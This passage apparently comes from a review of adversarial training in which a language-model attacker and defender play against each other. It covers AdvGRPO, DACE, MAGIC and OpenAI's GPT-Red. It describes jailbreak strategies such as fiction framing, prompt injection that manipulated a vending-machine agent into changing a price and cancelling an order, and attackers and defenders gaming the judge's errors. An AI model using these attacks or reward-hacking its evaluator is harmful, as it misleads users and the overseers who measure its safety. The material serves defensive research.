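AdvGRPO with the larger attacker cut the attack success rate by 75% from its baseline on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, while AdvGame cut it by 85% and 88% from its own baseline. AdvGRPO looks better on XSTest almost entirely because the baselines differ. The stronger attacker produced a more robust defender on every attack test, though this compares only a single run with each attacker.

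In an ablation with three runs per version, skipping the attacker's first stage raised the average success rate on WildJailbreak from 22% to 32% and the standard deviation between runs from 5 to 17 points. With so few runs, the difference between the averages could be due to chance.

### When the attacker repeats one trick

During AdvGRPO training, the attacker's prompts converged on requests for help with a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a bonus for the entropy of the attacker's first few tokens. The bonus varied the prompts' fictional or professional setting but not the underlying idea, and it reduced the attacker's success rate from 84% to 73%. A slightly larger bonus made the prompts incoherent.

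The KL penalty does little to prevent this. If a tenth of the reference attacker's prompts use fiction, an attacker that uses only those prompts has a divergence of $\log10\approx2.3$ from the reference, so the penalty at $\lambda=0.1$ is only 0.23. Even the exact best response would strongly favour one strategy. If fiction earned an average reward of 0.84 and another strategy 0.60, the best response would multiply the reference attacker's odds of using fiction over the other strategy by $e^{2.4}\approx11$.

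Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that a remedy has to reward variety between strategies. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this by sorting attacks into 120 categories, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of disguise, and giving the attacker a bonus for attacks that make the distribution over categories more even. Like the earlier entropy bonuses, this bonus acts as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, but the reference is a distribution over strategies, whereas the usual penalty compares probabilities token by token.

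DACE also addresses forgetting. A defender that learns to resist new attacks may become vulnerable again to old ones, so DACE stores successful attacks and mixes them into later training. It tracks how often each stored attack has worked recently, and tends to replay those that are still dangerous or that it has rarely tested.

The comparison with MAGIC, which has no such bonus, supports the diagnosis. Yu and colleagues tested the attackers from both methods on four models not used in training. The success rate of MAGIC's attacker fell from 44% after 150 steps to 14% after 300, below the 33% of an untrained attacker, while that of DACE's attacker rose from 63% to 68%. On Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo, a strong automated attack, succeeded 43% of the time against the defender trained with DACE, 55% against the one trained with MAGIC, and 75% against the original model.

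It is less certain that DACE's attacker uses many more strategies than MAGIC's. Its recent attacks covered 88% of the categories, compared with 46% for MAGIC, but the two distributions had nearly the same entropy, equivalent to about 32 equally common categories for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. The additional categories therefore contained few attacks. DACE's attacker also labels its own strategies, while Yu and colleagues had to label MAGIC's afterwards.

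These defenders all trained mainly on single prompts. In a test of attacks that spread a request over several messages, using ten strategies per request, at least one strategy worked for 79% of requests against DACE, 85% against MAGIC and 95% against the original model.

### GPT-Red and a population of defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the game, which used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. The game deals mainly with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The defender earns its reward by ignoring these instructions and finishing its original task.

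GPT-Red can test a draft attack on the defender, read the response and revise the attack before submitting it. This is closer to how people attack real systems than writing one prompt without feedback.

In early runs with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses reduced this problem, because no single attack worked on all of them. Wallace and colleagues took attacks found against one of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight, and many failed. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were also better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, including old ones, so the attacker did not forget earlier methods.

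GPT-Red found more working attacks than human experts in scenarios from a 2025 competition. It also manipulated a real AI agent that ran an office vending machine into changing a price and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the new model succeeded. On a type of injected text that imitates the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.6's robustness was 96%, compared with 5% for GPT-5.1. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this training. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the competition, but nobody had adapted those attacks to it. On the hardest tests, which used attacks, datasets and whole domains held out of training, its robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

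In a controlled experiment on a smaller model, robustness improved more and faster when training against an adapting attacker than against frozen ones. This is the best evidence that the game itself helped, because the AdvGame ablation showed only a modest benefit on one model.

### Exploiting the judge

The attacker is trained to maximise the judge's score, so it exploits the judge's mistakes as well as the defender's. Suppose one in a million prompts from the reference attacker makes the judge report a success when the answer is harmless. With a gain of 2 and $\lambda=0.1$, the tilt raises the odds of such prompts to 485 to 1 if no other prompt succeeds. As the defender improves, the attacker therefore relies more on the judge's errors, and the defender learns less about real attacks.

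The defender can exploit the judge too. In the AdvGame experiments, training rewards were higher with judges that gave scores or had fewer parameters, but in an ablation the score-based judge led to a less safe model. Different judges may use different scales, so only the independent tests can be used to compare the models' safety.

Liu and colleagues tested whether Self-RedTeam had only learned to exploit its classifier's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier and kept the original one for evaluation. The resulting model did better on 8 of 11 measures than one trained and evaluated with the same classifier. Attack success also fell in tests with other judges. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from exploiting a single classifier, though different classifiers may share some errors.

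Other groups added rules against the tricks they observed or expected. AdvGRPO gives the attacker's prompt a score of zero if the prompt itself appears to answer the harmful request, and gives the defender zero for switching to another script to confuse the judge. GPT-Red gets no reward for an attack that edits anything a real attacker could not reach. Attackers can also exploit programmed checks. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the defender had to avoid special symbols, and the attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese because the check counted Chinese characters as violations.
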